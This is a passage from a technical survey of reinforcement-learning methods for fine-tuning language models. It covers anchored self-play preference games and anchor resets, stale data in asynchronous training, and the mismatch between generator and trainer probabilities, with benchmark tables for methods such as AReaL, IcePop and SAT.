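A short argument limits the damage in general. At π_β, no rival can gain by switching, even after paying its own KL penalty. It follows that a rival π′ wins with probability at most

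1/2 + β · [KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π_β‖π_ref)].

At β = 0.01, a rival policy 5 nats from the reference can win at most 55% of the time. A rival that writes text the reference almost never produces can win much more often. Similarly, with a single reward, a fixed reference can keep the policy from reaching a rare but excellent response.

Lowering β brings the equilibrium closer to the true one but slows training. With λ at the smallest value that the theorem for magnetic mirror descent allows, the KL shrinks by a factor of 1 + β²/L² per round. In the example, reducing the KL tenfold takes 8 rounds at β = 0.1 and about 640 at β = 0.01. When β is much smaller than L, halving it roughly quadruples the number of rounds.

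Koriyama and Liang show that this drawback depends on how circular the preferences are. They analyse a variant in which the learner responds to the opponent's best anchored reply. Their condition replaces L with a quantity n, which can be smaller than L. To find n, they fit the win margins as well as possible with one separate term for each response and take the largest remaining error. If a single score per response explained every margin, n would be zero. In rock-paper-scissors the scores explain nothing, so n is 1/6, the same as L. When n is below β, their method converges at a geometric rate even without a penalty toward the last policy. If people's preferences are mostly consistent with scores, as seems plausible for many tasks, λ may matter less for avoiding cycles than for coping with noisy updates.

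### Moving the anchor

Resets offer a way to remove the bias without weakening β. Training solves the anchored game, makes the solution the new anchor and repeats. With exact solutions, each reset brings the policy closer to the original game's equilibrium, which we can call π°. Let a be the current anchor and π the solution of the game anchored to it. Since π is proportional to a(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β),

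KL(π°‖a) − KL(π°‖π) − KL(π‖a) = [P(π° ≻ π) − 1/2]/β.

The right-hand side is never negative, because no policy beats π° more than half the time. So KL(π°‖π) is smaller than KL(π°‖a) by at least KL(π‖a), the distance the policy moved.

In the example at β = 0.1, the first three solutions are 42/35/23, 34/40/26 and 29/40/31. The policy still circles, but its KL from the equilibrium roughly halves with each reset. After ten resets, every response's probability is within one percentage point of a third.

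Researchers disagree about how much of this holds for magnetic mirror descent. In *NashDreamer*, a paper on learning games such as poker, Holeček and Lisý (2026) compare it with regularised Nash dynamics, which subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and periodically resets the anchor. They write that regularised Nash dynamics provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions without always choosing the best. Wang and colleagues claim last-iterate convergence to the original equilibrium for their version of magnetic mirror descent.

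The two claims are compatible, because Holeček and Lisý describe an algorithm with a fixed anchor, while Wang and colleagues move theirs, and the guarantee comes from moving it. In theory, it makes no difference whether the penalty for distance from the anchor is in the reward or in the update. Wang and colleagues restate a result that one step of magnetic mirror descent equals a plain mirror-descent step of strength β + λ on a reward that already includes this penalty.

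However, Wang and colleagues prove less than they claim. They don't prove convergence with a moving anchor, KL penalties and a finite number of rounds between resets. Their theorem on moving anchors assumes that every anchored game is solved exactly, and it gives no convergence rate. A second theorem covers resets after a set number of rounds, as in practice, but its proof lets that number go to infinity, so each game is again solved exactly. A third allows approximate solutions and gives an error that falls as 1/√N after N resets. Its proof measures distance by squared differences between probabilities instead of KL, so it doesn't apply to the algorithm they use.

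A more serious problem is that the theory does not cover the version that Wang and colleagues ran. To save memory, they use the anchor as the opponent too, and replace both at each reset. The opponent is therefore fixed between resets, and so is the learner's reward, P(y ≻ a). By the two-penalty formula, the learner moves towards a policy proportional to a(y) · exp(P(y ≻ a)/β). Resetting to that policy and repeating is exactly plain mirror descent with β in place of λ, which spirals outward in the table. Stopping each stage early only makes the steps smaller.

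Models trained with that version still improved. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for safety with β = 0.2 and scored its responses with a separate cost model, where a lower score means a safer response.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | HH-Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 6.37 | 11.33 |
| First stage | −3.76 | 4.93 |
| Second stage | −8.96 | −0.87 |
| Third stage | −11.38 | −3.86 |
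| Same number of prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 |

Without self-play, training on three stages' worth of prompts worked about as well as training on the first stage alone, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to a fixed opponent. This comparison can't separate the effects of the opponent and the anchor, since the two change together. In another test, keeping only the anchor fixed throughout training also gave clearly worse results, so moving the anchor seems to have its own benefit.

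They also tried subtracting the penalty from the reward. In theory this is equivalent, but the cost on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts fell only to −4.81. That run used β = 0.02, a tenth of the main setting, so the placement of the penalty may not fully explain the smaller drop.

The gains in general abilities were small. Four stages of training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's average on six benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0. None of these runs was long enough to show whether the policy would eventually cycle, because one full cycle takes about 14 resets in the rock-paper-scissors example at β = 0.2.

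## When the policy that generates the data is out of date

In ordinary training, the learner can't update until the generator has finished every response in the batch. One reasoning problem may take 500 tokens and another 30,000, so many processors sit idle while the longest responses finish. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by running generation and learning on separate processors at the same time. But the learner keeps updating the policy during generation, so a response may come from a version that is several updates old.

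*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, which uses three quarters of its processors for generation. When new weights arrive, the generators load them and continue their half-finished responses, so a single response can contain text from several versions of the model. To limit staleness, the system works out which batch each new response will join and holds the prompt back if that batch is more than η updates away. Setting η = 0 makes training synchronous.

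With η = 8, the system trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics in 14.8 hours, compared with 41.0 hours when it ran synchronously. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was almost the same, at 42.2% with η = 8 and 42.0% when synchronous. A rival synchronous system took 33.6 hours, about 2.3 times as long as the run with η = 8.

An old sampling policy distorts the gradient estimate, because the batch has too many responses that have become less likely under the current policy and too few that have become more likely. Unlike an old KL reference, it doesn't affect π*, the policy that training aims for. Developers accept the distortion only because using older samples makes training faster.

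### One old policy with two jobs

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, point out that the old policy in PPO's probability ratio serves two purposes. It corrects for the data having been generated by another policy, which requires the sampling policy's probabilities. It also sets the centre of the clipping band, for which any recent policy will do. One policy can serve both purposes in synchronous training, but stale data requires a different policy for each.

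Their decoupled objective gives each job its own policy. For a token with advantage A, it is

(π_recent/μ) · min( w·A, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ), with w = π/π_recent,

where μ is the sampling policy. The first factor corrects for the age of the data, and the clipping limits how far the learner moves from the recent policy.

Suppose the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. The learner gives it 0.20 at the start of the current training step and 0.22 after a few updates on the batch. The advantage is 1 and the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

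| Objective | Learner's probability over the old policy's | Increases blocked above | Weight on the token's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, sampling policy as the old policy | 2.2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| PPO, recent policy as the old policy | 1.1 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| Decoupled | 1.1, then multiplied by 2 | 0.24 | 2.2 |

The learner now produces this token 2.2 times as often as the sampling policy did, so the correct weight is 2.2. In the first row, PPO blocks the update because of changes that earlier batches made. In the second row, the update goes through with half the weight it should have.

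Clipping around a stale policy also blocks updates that would move the learner further from that policy, while allowing those that move it back. If the advantage in the first row were −1, the update would go through at full strength, because it would bring the token's probability back towards 0.10. This fits the warning from Fu and colleagues that such clipping pulls the learner towards older, worse versions of itself.

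Hilton and colleagues also propose using an average of the learner's weights as the recent policy, because storing a copy from every update would take too much memory. With their setting, ρ = 0.889, the weights in the average have a mean age of eight updates. If the averaged policy gave the example token a probability of 0.18, clipping would block increases above 0.216, so an older average allows less movement. This average controls only how fast the policy changes, whereas the averaged KL references described earlier also change the objective.

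### Stale data in games and in AReaL

Hilton and colleagues tested the idea on 16 video games by storing data for a fixed number of rounds before using it. Both versions of ordinary PPO got worse with even slightly stale data. The version that used the recent policy for the correction became highly unstable, and the one that clipped around the sampling policy learned more slowly. The decoupled objective lost little performance until the data was about eight rounds old. With very stale data, clipping around the sampling policy had an advantage because the extra restraint kept training stable.

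The averaged version improved results slightly but consistently, even with fresh data. It beat standard PPO on all eight games not used to choose ρ, but required about 30% more computation. Fu and colleagues considered averaging too resource-intensive for large reasoning models, so AReaL uses the learner at the start of each training step as the recent policy. The table shows their percentage accuracy on AIME 2024 after 250 steps.

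| Maximum staleness η | Ordinary PPO | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The decoupled objective scored higher than ordinary PPO at every level of staleness, and its score fell by at most one point up to η = 8. Each figure comes from a single run, which probably explains why ordinary PPO did worse at η = 4 than at η = 16. On three other mathematics benchmarks, the decoupled objective was also well ahead at η = 4, but the gaps at other settings were often only a few points.

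When the lag is very small, correcting for it may not be worthwhile. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that uses unmodified GRPO and lets each generator finish its current batch before loading new weights, so each response comes from a single version of the weights.

### Same weights, different probabilities

Data can be off-policy even without lag, because the generating software and the training software can compute different probabilities from the same weights. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The differences are usually tiny but occasionally matter. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After "The problem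 states", the generating software generated "that", while the training software gave a probability of 56% to a colon followed by a line break.

To isolate the effect, the study built VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the training software's exactly. It then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with REINFORCE twice, once using VeXact and once using vLLM, a standard generator. Both runs made one update per batch so that the sampling policy was never out of date.

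| | Training reward | AIME 2024 validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. Since only the generator differed, this is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse by itself. But VeXact is slower than ordinary generators, so it is more useful for diagnosis than as a general fix.

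PPO and GRPO can either recompute the old policy's probabilities in the training software or use the ones the generator reports. Neither method solved the problem in a second experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40, partly recovered, and then dropped almost to zero after step 1,665. The KL estimates stayed nearly flat during the first decline, so they gave no warning of it. With the generator's probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93.

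The second failure is more surprising, because those probabilities are the right ones for correcting the data. But the gradient still comes from the training software, so an update may raise a token's probability there and lower it in the generator. In a short test on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

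### Where to centre the trust region

This mismatch complicates the case for the decoupled objective. The objective's first factor can correct for the generator's probabilities, but the clipping band only limits how far the policy moves from the recent policy as computed by the training software, and nothing limits the gap between the probabilities that the two programs compute.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the trust region has to be centred on the policy that generated the text. Their main evidence is the collapse of Divergence PPO with recomputed probabilities, described earlier. Their conclusion agrees with the improvement bounds, which depend on the distance from the sampling policy. They also estimate that skipping the recomputation cuts training costs by about 25%. Hilton and colleagues disagree, arguing that only the speed at which the policy changes matters.

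The two results may conflict less than they seem to. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the recomputed policy had the same weights as the sampling policy, so decoupling did not move the centre of the trust region to a newer policy. Its main effect was to leave the software gap out of the trust region. In AReaL, the sampling policy could be many updates old, so centring the trust region on it would have blocked a lot of useful learning. Neither experiment varied the lag and the software gap separately, so it is unclear which choice is better when both are large.

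### Masks, caps and discarded data

The direct way to correct the software mismatch is to multiply each token's gradient by k, the probability the training software gives the token divided by the probability the generator gives it with the same weights. This correction is right on average for that token, but a few very large ratios can dominate the batch. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured k on a trained mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Their upper bound on the gradient's error was more than 20 times as large with the exact correction as without it.

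Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group introduced IcePop, which discards a token's gradient when k falls outside a fixed range but keeps the rest of the response. With a range from 0.4 to 5, the mask drops a token with a generator probability of 0.01 if the training software gives it less than 0.004, a difference of only 0.006, but it drops a token at 0.90 only if the training software gives it less than 0.36. The mask therefore drops mostly rare tokens, a weakness it shares with ratio clipping.

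Discarding more tokens isn't necessarily safer. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), also at Ant Group, found that IcePop masked fewer tokens as training went on, even though the gap between the two programs was widening. When they narrowed the range to 0.4 to 5, the gap grew much wider. KPop, their replacement for IcePop, drops a token if the KL divergence between the two programs is too large. It calculates the divergence with the same two-item simplification as binary Divergence PPO. This rule gives more weight to large disagreements about likely tokens.

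Capping k keeps every token but reduces the largest weights. In tests by Qi and colleagues, however, methods with capped weights collapsed earlier than the same methods without caps. They suspect that the cap mostly weakens learning from rare tokens.

Yu and colleagues explain why rare tokens suffer. They found that the typical disagreement in log odds is about the same for likely and unlikely tokens, but its effect on k is not:

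k − 1 = (1 − p) · (e^s − 1),

where p is the training software's probability and s is the difference in log odds. If s is 1, k is 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 and 2.70 for one with p = 0.01. A fixed cap of 2 would reduce the second weight and leave the first alone. Their method instead caps k at 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant that sets how much disagreement to allow (here it is not a penalty strength). It had the best average over five mathematics benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

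Other systems reject whole responses that are too old. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter based on the share of a response's tokens that came from recent weights. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the age a response gains during generation from the age it gains while waiting for training. Its filter rejects more responses when the queue is fuller, which improved validation scores over unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the speed advantage. But rejecting a response wastes all the computation spent on it, and long responses are more likely to be rejected because they take longer to generate. If harder problems need longer answers, a strict filter could remove the data that the learner needs most.

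For mixture-of-experts models, another option is to reduce the mismatch itself. A small rounding difference can send a token to different sub-networks, which changes its probabilities abruptly. Routing replay, from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), records which sub-networks the generator used and makes the training software use the same ones. It discards no data but leaves other numerical differences in place.

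### A clipping band that adapts to staleness

In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure the combined effect of the policy's age and the software mismatch on each token, using the log ratio between the learner's probability and the generator's. Their method, SAT (staleness-adaptive trust region), narrows the clipping band for the tokens with the most extreme ratios.

1. Find q, the value that 90% of the absolute log ratios in the batch do not exceed.
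2. Leave the band unchanged for tokens with |d| up to q.
3. For the others, multiply the band's width by 1/(1 + (d/q)²), only on the side towards which the token has already moved.

If q is 0.05, a token with a ratio of 1.105 has d = 0.10, which is twice q. The upper side of its band shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04, so SAT blocks any further increase in the ratio. Ordinary clipping would allow the ratio to increase to 1.2.

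The narrowing depends only on the token's own ratio and q, so the rule is equivalent to ordinary clipping with a tighter band for each batch. The upper edge is about 1.03 when q is 0.01, 1.07 when q is 0.05 and 1.11 when q is 0.1. The band therefore widens when the whole batch is staler. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SAT responds to a token's staleness relative to its batch and need not become stricter as the lag grows.

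The experiments trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model on about 31,000 mathematics prompts. Each round used 256 prompts, with 16 responses to each. The generator received new weights after every update (lag 1) or every eight updates (lag 8). Some runs used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that gives every token in a response the same ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios. The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME 2024 at each run's best checkpoint.

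| Method | Lag 1 | Lag 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.25 | 30.17, later collapsed |
| GSPO | 32.25 | 31.46, later collapsed |
| GSPO with routing replay | 34.00 | 33.13 |
| Divergence PPO | 33.96 | 32.71 |
| SAT with GRPO | 32.71 | 32.08 |
| SAT with GSPO | 34.17 | 32.71 |
| SAT with GSPO and routing replay | 35.83 | 34.79 |

The full combination scored highest at both lags and did not collapse. It still lost about one point between lag 1 and lag 8, much like the other methods, so SAT did not make performance noticeably less sensitive to lag. Divergence PPO, routing replay and capped weights each avoided the collapse without SAT. Each result comes from a single training run, and AIME has only 30 problems, so gaps of one or two points could easily be noise.

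The comparison with plain GSPO may also overstate the benefit of SAT. Every method started with a band from 0.8 to 1.2, but in the GSPO runs a typical token's probability differed by only about 1% between the learner and the generator. Averaging over a response brings its ratio even closer to 1, so the fixed band probably almost never had any effect. SAT may have helped simply by making the band narrow enough to have one, in which case a well-chosen fixed band might work as well. Yang and colleagues did not test narrower fixed bands or any lag above eight.
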